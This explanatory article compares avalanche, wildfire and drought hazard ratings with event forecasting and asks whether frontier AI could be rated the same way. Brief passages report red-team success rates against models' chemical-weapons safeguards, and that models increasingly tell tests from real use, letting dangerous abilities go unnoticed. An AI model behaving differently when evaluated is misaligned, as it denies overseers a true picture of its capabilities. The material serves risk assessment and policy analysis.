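# Public hazard ratings for frontier AI: rating conditions instead of predicting events

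## What is a hazard rating, and how does it differ from a prediction?

A hazard rating is a published level of current danger, renewed on a schedule. Avalanche services rate mountain regions from 1 to 5 through the winter, and fire and drought agencies have their own scales. None of them says which slope will slide or which forest will burn. An event prediction is a statement, usually a probability, that a specified incident will happen by a specified date. Much of the public argument about the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that run on them) is about event predictions. Whether anyone could produce hazard ratings for frontier AI is a newer question.

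### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

In a hypothetical example, wind has piled fresh snow over a weak layer on a steep slope in January, and four skiers are crossing the flat ground below.

The loaded slope is the hazard, a source of possible harm in its present state. In *Avalanche Hazard, Danger and Risk*, a 2008 paper for avalanche professionals, Statham writes that the hazard depends on how likely the snow is to release and how destructive the avalanche would be. The hazard is the same whether or not the skiers are there. Statham says it is common for the hazard to be high when nothing is at risk.

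Exposure means the people, systems or property that a hazard could reach. The party is exposed while it is in the avalanche's path, and moving a few metres can greatly change its exposure. Vulnerability is how much harm the exposed people or things would suffer if the hazard struck. Carrying a transceiver makes a skier less vulnerable, because its radio signal helps companions find them under the snow. An old tree next to the skier is less vulnerable still. In Statham's example, a size 2 avalanche can hurt the person, while the tree might withstand anything below size 4.

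Risk is the likelihood and size of harm, given hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If the ski patrol closes the area, the risk to the party disappears, although the snow has not changed. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a reference work from the United Nations' disaster risk office, applies the same four terms to disasters in general.

In everyday speech, people call all of this "risk", but an avalanche danger level covers only the hazard. (Avalanche forecasters use "danger" and "hazard" as synonyms.) Statham says explicitly that the danger scale contributes to an evaluation of risk but is not one by itself. Skiers have to assess the rest, because only they know where they are going and how well they can look after themselves.

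### Three statements about the same snow

"An avalanche will hit this road on Tuesday" is a prediction about one event, in one place, on one day. It is very easy to check by Wednesday morning, but almost nobody could justify making it.

The forecast "There is a 5% chance of an avalanche reaching the road this week" names an event and a deadline, but it has to be checked against how often the event happens. Over many weeks with the same forecast, an avalanche should reach the road in about one week in twenty. A single quiet week is therefore weak evidence that the 5% figure is right. If a rival forecaster had put the chance at 20%, a quiet week would have a probability of 0.95 under the first forecast and 0.80 under the second, so it would favour the 5% forecast by a factor of only about 1.2. Ten independent quiet weeks in a row would favour it by a factor of between five and six.

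The obvious source of such a figure is a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. If the road's log records avalanches in 12 of the past 240 winter weeks, the base rate is 5%, and the forecaster can adjust up or down from there based on this week's snow.

In the European Avalanche Warning Services' *Avalanche Danger Scale*, level 4 of 5 means that triggering is likely on many steep slopes, even from a low additional load such as a skier. The forecaster is rating the state of the snow and what would happen if somebody stepped onto such slopes. The rating can be right even if nobody does and the day passes without an injury. The warning itself may keep skiers at home and persuade the road crew to close the road.

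Observers can still find evidence that the forecaster was wrong. Level 4 comes with typical signs, such as widespread recent avalanches, cracks that run through the snow, and the "whumpf" of a layer collapsing underfoot. If observers find none of these, and their tests keep showing well-bonded snow across the region, the level was probably too high, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Ratings, like predictions, can be about the future. The definition of level 4 includes the word "likely", and EAWS's *Determination of the avalanche danger level in regional avalanche forecasting* (2025) allows forecasters to assess the snow either as it is now or as they expect it to be. In its example, the snowpack is fairly stable today, but new snow is due by tomorrow. The forecaster then has to assess tomorrow's snowpack with the new layer included, and will probably find it much less stable. A rating also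 covers a region and a period, but unlike a prediction, it doesn't name an event on a particular slope at a particular hour.

A danger level reflects how large the avalanches could be as well as how likely they are, so it isn't simply a rounded probability. The teaching version of EAWS's *Avalanche Danger Scale* includes two cases that show how the lower level can go with the higher chance of a release. Small, fresh wind slabs that a single skier can easily set off usually get level 2. A weak layer deep in the snowpack often gets level 3, even though a skier could set it off in only a few spots, because the results are often fatal.

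The levels form an ordinal scale, meaning that they are ranked but the distances between them are unknown. EAWS offers a rough guess that level 3 is probably about twice as dangerous as level 2, but warns against adding levels together. Averaging a 2 and a 4 to get a 3 is meaningless for the same reason, and so is describing a move from 3 to 4 as a rise of one third.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

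Nobody has a log of AI catastrophes like the one for the road. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that historical data are sparse or absent, particularly for very unlikely and very severe harms, and that analysts may have to rely on expert judgement instead. Estimates differ a good deal. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives several for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population by 2050. A panel of experts put it at 2%. On a similar question, the median estimate from four leading AI models was 6%, with a range of 1.5% to 7.5%. There is no record of past cases to check any of these figures against.

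The present state of the technology is much easier to assess. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Like a road crew responding to a slope loaded with snow, the companies acted on a worrying condition they had found, and they did not need a forecast of an attack by a certain date to do so.

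A rating for frontier AI could draw on three conditions of this kind:

- **Capability level** is what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks or biology, as measured by tests.
- **Deployment breadth** is how many people and systems can use a model, and with what access and autonomy. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more at the start of 2026.
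- **The safeguard gap** is the difference between the protection that a capability calls for and the protection in place.

Companies have already written down part of what is needed to assess the safeguard gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that they share capability thresholds, the points at which an ability would pose a severe risk and the developer would have to add new protections. Outsiders can test how well the existing protections hold. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attempt to break a model's safeguards against chemical-weapons requests had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

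The avalanche analogy is only rough. Some of the people who can use a powerful model are more like a skier who might trigger the avalanche than like the party below. The European avalanche scale describes how easily one skier could trigger an avalanche, but not how many skiers are on the slope. An AI rating that counted users would therefore cover more than hazard in Statham's sense. It would still leave out much of vulnerability, such as how well hospitals have secured their networks.

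There is also less agreement about what counts as a dangerous event in AI than there is for avalanches. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), uses the usual engineering definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm, but finds it unclear which hazardous events developers should identify in a frontier system. Hazardous conditions in AI are also not always observable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Even when a test is sound, Ziosi and colleagues stress that evaluation results cannot express risk on their own.

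### The case for ratings and the case for event prediction

The argument for ratings starts from what people can check. A rater has to defend claims about models, users and safeguards as they are today, and can do so without knowing how often AI catastrophes happen. A year without a disaster does not discredit the level, and a disaster is not needed to vindicate it. One level can also serve readers in very different positions. A hospital whose AI agents can open patient records and a household that uses a chatbot for recipes could look at the same number and take different precautions, as a ski tourer and a road crew do now. (The household has less control than the ski tourer, though. It can give up its chatbot and still suffer when somebody else's AI attacks the power grid.)

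Predictions have some advantages over ratings. A dated prediction of a named event can be publicly shown to be wrong, and forecasters who answer many questions build a record that others can score. An official can also multiply a probability by the cost of the event and compare the result with the price of a precaution, which nobody can do with "level 4". Lack of precedent need not prevent such estimates. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and calls for the same approach to the most severe AI risks. Forecasters can also take account of present conditions. When the Forecasting Research Institute had its four AI models assume unusually fast progress in capabilities over the next six months, their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose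 by a factor of 1.42.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone knows which conditions are dangerous. Avalanche forecasters can rate a snowpack a 4 because they and their predecessors have seen what such snowpacks do. For the gravest AI risks, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concludes that the conditions that could trigger them remain insufficiently understood. If that is right, the lack of past cases is a problem for both prediction and rating, because there is no base rate for forecasts and no evidence that conditions rated 4 lead to more harm than those rated 2. Research on the link between conditions and harm is still at an early stage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, used a workshop of 22 experts to draw up an agenda of open questions. Ratings are probably better supported for misuse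 and crime, where the World Internet Conference finds that real harm has already occurred, even though they were first attractive because catastrophes lack precedent.

As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to publish a standing public hazard rating for frontier AI. Gray Swan's tracker comes close in name, but it presents 78 reports on separate models and no overall danger level. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard behind the figures from the four AI models, runs every week and gives probabilities of events. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, says there is "no common measuring stick" for dangerous models. It would have federal agencies publish a common set of AI hazard levels within six months, similar to the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards, with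 required safeguards for each level. The levels would classify the models themselves, which is closer to marking a slope on the map as avalanche terrain than to issuing a danger level for the day.

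## How do avalanche services turn snow conditions into a danger level?

Forecasters always have to set tomorrow's danger level from incomplete evidence. This might include weather-station readings, a weather forecast, reports of fresh avalanches, a few stability tests from the field and sometimes a computer simulation of the snow layers. Nobody can test every slope in a region. *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool* (Müller, Techel and Mitterer, 2025) explains how European forecasters use this evidence to choose a danger level from 1 to 5. It also states that avalanche danger cannot be measured or calculated in a strict sense. The level is an expert's judgement, and the procedure is meant to keep different experts' judgements consistent.

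### Four questions about tomorrow's snow

In North America, the standard procedure is the conceptual model of avalanche hazard, which Statham and several colleagues published in 2018. It has four questions, and the forecaster answers them in order:

1. What type of avalanche problem is there? A "problem" here is a typical way for avalanches to start, such as slabs of wind-blown snow, or an old weak layer that stays weak long after later snow has buried it.
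2. Where in the terrain is it? Wind slabs might lie only on the sheltered side of ridges, and wet snow only on low, sunny slopes.
3. How likely is an avalanche? This depends on how easily the snow releases and how widespread the problem is.
4. How big would the avalanche be?

If there are two problems, the forecaster plots each one on a chart of likelihood against size. In an example that Müller and colleagues reproduce, slabs on an old weak layer are "possible" and could range from size 2 to size 4. Slabs from the latest storm are "likely" to "almost certain", but mostly around size 2.

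Statham and colleagues deliberately ended the model there, without a danger level, and designed it for guides and road crews as well as public forecasters. Müller and colleagues think European services were slow to adopt it partly because it lacks that last step and partly because its vocabulary works poorly in many European languages. Even in English, avalanche professionals assign widely different numbers to words such as "likely".

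### The European matrix

European forecasters ask much the same questions but then use a look-up table, the EAWS matrix, to find the danger level. They need it because the danger scale has gaps. The scale defines level 2 as a snowpack that is only moderately well bonded on *some* steep slopes, and level 3 as one that is moderately to poorly bonded on *many*. Moderately to poorly bonded snow on *some* slopes fits neither definition. Bavarian forecasters drew up the first widely used table in 2003, and EAWS adopted the current version in June 2025.

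The matrix has three inputs.

**Snowpack stability** describes how easily the snow at a single spot gives way. If stability is very poor, avalanches can release on their own. If it is poor, one skier is enough to trigger one. If it is fair, triggering one usually takes a larger load, such as explosives, and if it is good, the snow does not release.

**Frequency** is the share of points in a region's avalanche terrain that fall in a given stability class. If 60 out of 1,000 points had very poor stability, the frequency of that class would be 6%. Forecasters can't count the points in practice, so they choose between "many", "some", "a few" and "none or nearly none". No fixed percentage separates "some" from "many".

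**Avalanche size** runs from 1 to 5, based on destructive potential. A size 1 avalanche is unlikely to bury anyone unless the terrain is unfavourable, a size 3 can bury and destroy a car, and a size 5 can devastate the landscape. The forecaster enters the largest size that people should be prepared for.

The forecaster starts with the worst stability class, very poor, and estimates how common it is. If no spots or almost none have very poor stability, the forecaster considers poor, and then fair. If even the weakest snow has good stability, the danger level is 1. Otherwise, the forecaster looks up the level in a table with 45 cells, one for each combination of three stability classes, three frequencies and five avalanche sizes. Each cell gives a recommended level, and about half also give a second level in brackets, for cases where forecasters disagree.

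Hazard depends on the size of avalanches as well as their likelihood, so a day with many small avalanches can be as hazardous as a day with only a few very large ones, according to *The environmental danger of avalanches*, an explainer for the public.

### A case worked through the matrix

Müller and colleagues give this example. The mountains are well covered in snow, and there is no pronounced old weak layer. Over the next 24 hours, 40 cm of new snow will fall above the treeline, with moderate to strong north-westerly winds at times. In the areas where avalanches typically start, the temperature will rise from −10°C to about −3°C.

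The forecaster identifies two problems. New snow, whether loose or in slabs, is a problem on slopes facing any direction above the treeline. Wind slabs are a problem on east- and south-facing slopes, where a north-westerly wind drops the snow it carries. How large the wind-slab avalanches could get depends on how much snow falls and where the wind puts it, which is uncertain, so the forecaster looks up two sizes for them.

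| Problem | Stability | Frequency | Largest size | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose new snow | Very poor | Many | 1 | 2 (3) |
| Slabs of new snow | Poor | Many | 2 | 3 |
| Wind slabs, smaller case | Very poor | Some | 2 | 3 |
| Wind slabs, larger case | Very poor | Some | 3 | 3 (4) |

The loose snow is the least dangerous because its avalanches would be small, even though it is the most unstable and occurs in many places. Both kinds of slab indicate level 3, so the forecaster would normally publish a 3.

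Level 4 would also be defensible. If the forecaster expects the larger wind slabs, the matrix cell that applies has a 4 in brackets. The two problems also overlap on the eastern and southern slopes, and the matrix instructions allow a higher level there than either problem would get alone. The forecaster has to decide how far to trust the snowfall forecast.

If the forecaster judged that there were "many" spots with very poor stability instead of "some", and still expected size 3, the recommended level would be 4 rather than 3. The level can therefore depend on how the forecaster classifies frequency, which Müller and colleagues single out as the hardest of the three inputs to define. They also consider "some" a particularly broad class.

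A forecaster who is unsure between several cells marks them all and takes the danger level that appears most often, or the higher one if there is a tie. When two problems affect different parts of a region, such as wet snow low down and wind slabs high up, the higher danger level applies to the whole region unless the bulletin can give separate ratings.

### The five levels and the advice that goes with them

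The European scale dates from 1993. Before that, the Alpine countries had their own scales with six to eight levels, which was awkward for people skiing across borders. The official definitions describe the snow and how easily it releases, and some services add advice on what to do. For example, Dolomiti Meteo's *European Avalanche Danger Scale* advises watching for unstable snow on isolated terrain features at level 1. City and Borough of Juneau's *North American Public Avalanche Danger Scale* recommends against travel in avalanche terrain at level 4 and advises avoiding all avalanche terrain at level 5.

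EAWS is revising its scale, and the *Proposal of the updated European Avalanche Danger Scale* includes travel advice for every level. The table below combines the current definitions with the proposed advice.

| Level | Current definition, shortened | Proposed travel advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Generally only a heavy load can trigger an avalanche, in isolated areas of very steep, extreme terrain | Watch for unstable snow where an avalanche would have serious consequences |
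| 2, moderate | Mainly heavy loads can trigger avalanches, particularly on the steep slopes that the bulletin names | Evaluate snow and terrain carefully, and identify features of concern |
| 3, considerable | Even a light load can trigger avalanches, particularly on the steep slopes that the bulletin names | Choose routes cautiously and make conservative decisions |
| 4, high | Even a light load is likely to trigger avalanches on many steep slopes | Travel in avalanche terrain is not recommended |
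| 5, very high | Numerous very large avalanches release on their own, even on moderately steep ground | Avoid all avalanche terrain |

A light load is a single skier riding gently, or a group that is spread out. A heavy load is a group of skiers close together, a snowmobile or an explosive charge. Much of the difference between levels 2 and 3 is that at level 3 one careful person can be enough to trigger an avalanche.

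The proposal also has a column for public safety authorities, so a mayor and a ski tourer can use the same danger level for very different decisions. At level 2, authorities generally don't need to take any measures. At level 3, exposed roads may occasionally be at risk. At level 5, authorities often have to evacuate people or restrict access.

Members accepted the draft for consultation in June 2025, except for black as the colour of level 5, which they replaced with dark red. EAWS (2025) scheduled the final vote for October 2026 and the introduction of the new scale for the winter of 2027/28. The revision changes the wording but keeps the five levels. In its call for survey responses, *Whether you're a beginner or an avalanche expert, your opinion counts* (2026), EAWS promises that forecasters will keep applying the levels as before and that the descriptions will use fewer technical terms.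 A later section covers whether people understand the levels and act on them.

### What the bulletin adds below the number

The danger level is a small part of an avalanche bulletin. EAWS's *Information Pyramid* sets the order of information for all member services. The level comes first, followed by the places where avalanches are most likely (the "core zone"), the avalanche problems, a description of the danger, and then the snowpack and weather. Measurements from automatic stations can go at the end. This order lets readers in a hurry stop after the level, but still gives mountain guides enough detail to check the forecaster's reasoning.

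The Swiss warnings for 21 November 2026 show why readers need the elevation and slope details as well as the danger level. That morning Naturgefahrenportal (2026), the federal government's natural-hazards site, listed avalanche danger at level 4 for several regions, including Wildhorn and Montana. The warnings ran from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. and listed new snow as the reason. They applied above 2,200 metres, on slopes facing from west through north-east to south-east. Someone who read only the "4" would not have known that the warning excluded slopes facing due south and all terrain below 2,200 metres.

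Even the full bulletin is too general for judging a particular slope, EAWS states, because the services have limited data.

### Why terrain has a separate rating

The danger level doesn't capture how slopes differ, though some are dangerous in almost any winter and others are nearly always harmless. The European matrix doesn't use terrain features as a separate input because one level usually has to cover a whole region. Forecasters mention these features in the text instead.

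Canada rates terrain on a separate scale. Parks Canada, the national parks agency, introduced the Avalanche Terrain Exposure Scale in the 2000s. Its original version has three classes. Simple terrain is mostly gentle or forested, and people have many ways to avoid the few places that avalanches reach. Challenging terrain has well-defined avalanche paths, which people can avoid by choosing their route carefully. Complex terrain has many overlapping paths or wide stretches of steep, open slope, with little chance of going around them.

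A route can keep its terrain class for years, while the danger level may change overnight. A skier needs both ratings because, at level 3, a route through simple terrain may be a reasonable choice when one through complex terrain isn't. If a service merged the two ratings, a gentle forest route on a dangerous day and a steep open face on a quiet day might get the same score. The skier would then not know whether to wait for better snow or pick an easier route. With separate ratings, services also don't have to reclassify routes after every snowfall.

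Forecasters also have to distinguish the location of a problem from the frequency of weak spots. Wind slabs may be present on every sheltered slope above the treeline, but only a few spots on those slopes may be weak enough for a skier to trigger. Müller and colleagues warn that a forecaster who mistakes the area with the problem for the number of weak spots will probably overestimate the frequency and publish too high a danger level.

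### How well forecasters agree

No instrument measures the true danger level, so much of the research compares the levels that different forecasters assign. Forecasters can agree and still be wrong, but if two services assign different levels to the same snow conditions, at least one of those levels is misleading.

The matrix combines judgments that often differed. In 2022, Müller and colleagues asked forecasters across Europe to assign a danger level to every combination of stability, frequency and size. The forecasters had to work alone and could name a second choice if they were torn. The researchers received 60 replies. They added 14 tables that members of their working group had filled in, in two rounds three years apart, and two tables based on data analyses, for a total of 76 responses from 12 countries. The recommended level in each cell is the median, the middle answer when all are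 ranked.

Almost everyone agreed at the extremes. Level 5 got 99% of the votes for widespread, very poor stability and size 5 avalanches, and level 1 got 97% for a few spots with fair stability and size 1 avalanches. Opinions differed more for the combinations in between. On average, the recommended level in a cell had 67% of the votes, and in seven cells it had 55% or less. In 27 of the 45 cells, the answers were spread widely enough that the researchers also recorded a second level.

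Some of the differences were between countries. On average, Scottish forecasters gave level 5 to five cells, while Norwegian and Swiss forecasters gave it to two. Since Italy and Norway together supplied 33 of the 76 responses, a different mix of countries might have produced a slightly different table.

Forecasters across Europe then tried the matrix in their daily work. In four cells, they nearly always chose the same level, so the researchers removed the bracketed alternative. Forecasters hardly ever used six cells, so nobody could check the levels in them. Two common combinations stayed ambiguous. One is very poor stability in some spots with size 3 avalanches, the larger wind-slab case in the example above. The other is poor stability in some spots with size 2 avalanches, where the recommended level is 2 but some services often publish a 3.

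The trials also showed that forecasters who relied on the matrix tended to stick with its first recommendation. That makes services more consistent, but it also makes agreement between forecasters weaker evidence that a rating is correct, because two forecasters who look up the same cell will get the same number even if that number is wrong.

A better table would not remove most of the inconsistency. Müller and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to consistency is now the inputs. Two forecasters may agree on what danger level a combination of inputs deserves but disagree about whether the weak spots are "some" or "many". Müller and colleagues report considerable variation between neighbouring services and between forecasters in the same service.

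Avalanche services disagree about where the danger level applies. According to EAWS, some forecasters and practitioners, for example in Switzerland, take it to describe the core zone, with the danger about one level lower elsewhere. Others, for example in Germany, take it to describe the entire region, with the core zone marking the worst places. A rating of 3 can therefore mean about level 2 on a Swiss slope outside the core zone, but level 3 on a similar German slope.

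At the same 2025 meeting, representatives of German and Austrian mountaineering groups asked for finer steps within the levels in every country. The Swiss warnings from November already had them, giving the level as "4-", the lower part of level 4. Forecasters replied that the subdivisions have no clear common definition, and that services should first settle their differences over the five whole levels. Finer steps would help a skier who wants to know if a 3 is nearly a 4, but they are of little use if forecasters can't reliably tell the existing levels apart.

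Computers have helped more with the evidence than with choosing the danger level. Swiss researchers have trained models that predict the danger level for dry snow, but Müller and colleagues say that assigning levels remains primarily subjective. They suggest that machine learning combined with snowpack simulations could estimate how weak layers are developing or how likely avalanches are to release. They also recommend more training for forecasters, and combining separate assessments from several forecasters in the same service.

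There is some evidence that the levels follow real differences in the snow. Müller and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of stability tests and avalanche observations from Switzerland and Norway. It found that the weakest spots became more common as the danger level rose, while the size of the largest avalanches increased only at the higher levels. This supports the matrix's emphasis on frequency, although forecasters find frequency the hardest input to judge.

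### Why so many people die at level 3

Someone planning a tour mainly needs to know how much more dangerous each level is than the one below. EAWS publishes rough figures for how often forecasters issue each level and what share of avalanche deaths occur at it. Dividing a level's share of deaths by its share of the season gives a crude index of how deadly a day at that level is. An index of 1 means that a day at that level is as deadly as the season's average day.

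| Level | Share of the winter season | Share of deaths | Deaths relative to days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 20% | About 5% | 0.25 |
| 2 | About 50% | About 30% | 0.6 |
| 3 | About 30% | About 50% | 1.7 |
| 4 | A few days | About 10% | Not exact, but probably the highest of the four |

By this measure, a day at level 3 is nearly three times as deadly as a day at level 2, and nearly seven times as deadly as a day at level 1. The steps are also unequal. Going from 1 to 2 adds about 0.35 to the index, and going from 2 to 3 adds about 1.1. If level 4 were in force on 2% of days, its index would be 5, and the step from 3 to 4 would be larger still. (The 2% is only an illustration, since EAWS gives no percentage for level 4.)

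Half of all avalanche deaths occur at level 3 because it is both dangerous and common. Level 4 is more dangerous but very rare. Level 2 is much safer, but it is in force for half the winter, so deaths still accumulate.

The index measures deaths per day rather than per skier, so it probably understates how much the risk differs between levels. Suppose 1,000 people go touring on a typical day at level 2 and only 600 at level 3. If a day at level 3 has 2.8 times as many deaths, the risk per person is about 4.7 times as high. At level 4, the advice is to stay out of avalanche terrain, so presumably even fewer people go touring. That keeps the death toll down, but the snow is no safer. People who do go out may also choose gentler slopes, in which case even the risk per skier would understate the danger on a steep slope.

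To separate these effects, researchers need to know how many people went out and where, as well as how many died. Studies of backcountry skiing have found that avalanche risk is correlated with the forecast level, as Müller and colleagues note. But ranking the levels by total deaths alone would put level 3 first and level 4 below level 2, which is the wrong order for a skier deciding whether to go out today.

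## What do wildfire and drought ratings do differently?

Avalanche forecasters judge the snow and then look up a danger level. Fire agencies can rely more on a formula, because temperature, humidity, wind and rain are easy to measure and account for much of how a fire burns. Drought experts compare this season's dryness with earlier years in the same place, so their levels describe how unusual conditions are. Both methods have had problems. Australia's fire index went past the top of its scale, and the experts who draw the American drought map have to decide what counts as "unusual" in a changing climate, while ranchers' aid depends on the answer.

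### How a fire would behave if one started

Nobody knows in advance where lightning will strike or who will drop a cigarette, so fire agencies rate how a fire would behave if one started. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) sets standards for US fire agencies. According to its *NFDRS System Inputs and Outputs*, the official guide to the US National Fire Danger Rating System, the main index describes the flames to expect "if a fire occurs" in the area's worst fuel, weather and terrain. A hot, windy day can therefore deserve a very high rating even if no fire starts.

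The system dates from 1964, and NWCG's *Fire Danger Background* lists several revisions since then, the latest in 2016. The calculation begins with moisture, because damp vegetation burns poorly. Temperature, humidity and rain determine how wet the dead vegetation is, which the system tracks by size class. Grass and small twigs adjust to the air within about an hour, while thick logs take about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A shower can make the grass safe for an afternoon but hardly affect the logs. The system estimates moisture in living plants separately. It then adds wind and slope, which both push flames towards unburnt fuel.

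The calculation produces four figures. Texas A&M AgriLife's *Outputs of the NFDRS (National Fire Danger Rating System)* briefly defines the first three.

- The Spread Component rates how fast the front of the fire would advance.
- The Energy Release Component reflects how much heat each square foot would give off at the front. It leaves out wind, so it changes slowly over a season, and NWCG prefers it to log moisture as a measure of drought.
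- The Burning Index combines these two into a measure of how hard the fire would be to contain. Dividing it by ten gives the expected flame length in feet.
- The Ignition Component is the probability that a spark or ember would start a fire that crews have to put out.

The Burning Index comes from a modified version of Byram's equation, a standard formula for flame length. In US units it is

BI = 3.01 × (SC × ERC)^0.46

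where SC is the Spread Component and ERC the Energy Release Component. Suppose SC is 20 and ERC is 60. The Burning Index is then about 79, which means flames of nearly 8 feet. If the wind picks up and doubles SC to 40, the index rises to about 108, and the flames to nearly 11 feet. As a rule of thumb, people with hand tools can attack the front of a fire while its flames are below about 4 feet, and bulldozers can do so up to about 8. Beyond 11 feet, attacking the front is usually futile. The stronger wind has therefore taken this fire from the limit of what bulldozers can handle to the limit of what anyone can.

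The US system once included forecasts of ignitions as well. *National Fire Danger Rating System*, an archived federal description, includes two indices that projected how many fires people and lightning would start each day. A value of 100 meant ten fires per million acres. The Ignition Component has a narrower scope because it assumes there is already a spark.

Raters of AI hazards could likewise assume that there is an attacker. They could estimate how far the attacker would get with today's models and how well defenders could contain the attack, without guessing how many attackers there are. Like an avalanche danger level, the rating would cover the hazard and not the whole risk.

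### When the index passed 100

For about half a century, Australian agencies used an index by Alan McArthur, a government forester. In the 1960s he designed a circular slide rule on which firefighters could set the day's weather and read off a number. He chose 100 to represent the worst conditions then known, those of Black Friday, 13 January 1939, when bushfires in Victoria killed 71 people.

Noble, Bary and Gill turned the slide rule for forests into an equation in 1980:

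FFDI = 2 × exp(−0.45 + 0.987 ln D − 0.0345 H + 0.0338 T + 0.0234 V)

D is a drought factor from 0 to 10, H is relative humidity in per cent, T is temperature in degrees Celsius and V is wind speed in kilometres per hour. In roughly McArthur's worst case, with the driest fuel, 40°C, 15% humidity and a wind of 54 km/h, the index is about 101. The equation doesn't cap the index at 100, so at 46°C and 5% humidity, with the same fuel and wind, it is about 174.

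On Black Saturday, 7 February 2009, the fire danger index in Victoria went far above 100, and above 150 at some weather stations. The fires killed 173 people.

At the time, the highest public category was "extreme", and it began at 50, so a day at 55 and a day at 170 had the same rating. Firefighters could see the difference in the number, but the public could not tell a bad summer day from the worst fire weather on record. Before 2009, people with well-prepared homes could choose between leaving early and staying to fight the fire, but the scale did not identify days when staying was hopeless.

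Officials responded by splitting the top category into three. "Severe" covered 50 to 74, "extreme" covered 75 to 99, and a new level, "catastrophic" ("Code Red" in Victoria), covered 100 and above. Officials advised people to leave on catastrophic days. The change was sensible, but it altered the meaning of "extreme", a word people already knew. A day at 60 was extreme in 2008 and only severe in 2010, so anyone who counted extreme days across the two periods would have found a drop caused by the new definition.

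Values above 100 are also less reliable. An equation can produce a value for weather its designer never saw, but there are few or no observed fires to check whether a day at 170 is as much worse as the number suggests.

### The Australian system since 2022

Australia replaced McArthur's index in 2022. The peer-reviewed *Introduction to the Australian Fire Danger Rating System* describes this as the most significant change to the country's fire danger forecasting in more than 50 years. One reason was that McArthur's system had models only for forest and grass. The new system has eight models, including ones for savanna, pine plantations and spinifex, a spiky desert grass. The other reason was that the old ratings were not working for the public. Earlier research had found that people struggled to describe what fire danger was and could not recall doing anything about it, according to the International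 Association of Wildland Fire's *The Future of Forecasting Fire Danger*. The designers therefore chose fewer levels, logical colours, plain English and messages about what to do.

Australia's fire danger rating system has two products, according to *AFDRS design* by AFAC, the council of Australian and New Zealand fire and emergency agencies. Agencies use the Fire Behaviour Index, which runs from zero to "100-plus" (Bureau of Meteorology, *Fire weather services*). The public gets one of four ratings, each with an instruction.

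| Rating | Fire Behaviour Index | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | Below 12 | None |
| Moderate | 12 to 23 | Plan and prepare |
| High | 24 to 49 | Be ready to act |
| Extreme | 50 to 99 | Take action now to protect your life and property |
| Catastrophic | 100 and above | For your survival, leave bushfire risk areas |

The thresholds are meant to correspond to real changes on the ground. *A framework for defining fire danger to support fire management operations*, a peer-reviewed account of the research prototype, starts a new category where fires behave differently enough that managers need another strategy, or where the consequences become more serious. If a fire breaks out on a day rated extreme, the agencies can check the rating by comparing the fire's behaviour with the category's description, but they can't do this where there is no fire.

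Tasmania Fire Service's *Fire Danger Rating System Explained* points out that the index number also shows whether a day is near the top or the bottom of its level. An extreme day at 52 is very different from one at 97. These finer steps come from a formula, unlike the subdivided avalanche levels in Switzerland.

A rating has to cover a whole district, and conditions vary within it. The agencies calculate the index for small grid cells and take the 90th percentile, as AFAC's *An Explanation of Fire Weather District Ratings Calculations* (2026) sets out. If 950 cells in a district of 1,000 have an index of 60 and the other 50 have 110, the 90th percentile is 60 and the district is rated extreme, even though conditions in those 50 cells are catastrophic. If 150 cells have an index of 110, the 90th percentile rises to 110 and the whole district is rated catastrophic. The choice of 90% is open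 to argument, but it is published, whereas European avalanche services still disagree about whether their level describes the worst part of a region or all of it.

The new top level is open-ended, so a day at 250 would again have the same public rating as a day at 100. That may matter less than it did in 2009, because people are already told to leave at that level and there is no stronger advice to give. Changing the scale also had legal consequences. Western Australia's emergency services department (DFES) warned businesses in its *AFDRS Information Sheet* that going from six ratings to four would affect an act and two sets of regulations that refer to the ratings by name.

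### Drought levels as ranks

Fire danger has the same physical meaning everywhere. Flames of 11 feet are as hard to fight in Tasmania as in Texas. Drought is harder to define. Colorado Climate Center's *US Drought Monitor 101* (2026) cites a count of more than 150 definitions, and 8 inches of rain a year is normal in some places and a disaster in others. The US Drought Monitor, a national map published weekly since 1999, therefore uses ranks. Experts from the National Drought Mitigation Center at the University of Nebraska, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) produce it.

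The National Drought Mitigation Center's *How are the Drought Categories Assigned?* explains the method using 100 years of rainfall from a Nebraska weather station. It sorts the years from driest to wettest, and each year's position in that order determines its drought level. The percentile bands below come from the U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Classification*.

| Level | Percentile | Position among 100 years, driest first | How often to expect it |
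|---|---|---|---|
| D0, abnormally dry | 20 to 30 | 21 to 30 | Every 3 to 5 years |
| D1, moderate drought | 10 to 20 | 11 to 20 | Every 5 to 10 years |
| D2, severe drought | 5 to 10 | 6 to 10 | Every 10 to 20 years |
| D3, extreme drought | 2 to 5 | 3 to 5 | Every 20 to 50 years |
| D4, exceptional drought | 0 to 2 | 1 and 2 | Once or twice in 100 years |

The driest year at the station was 2012, with about 11.5 inches of rain, so it counts as D4. The eighth-driest year would be D2. The 70 wettest years get no level.

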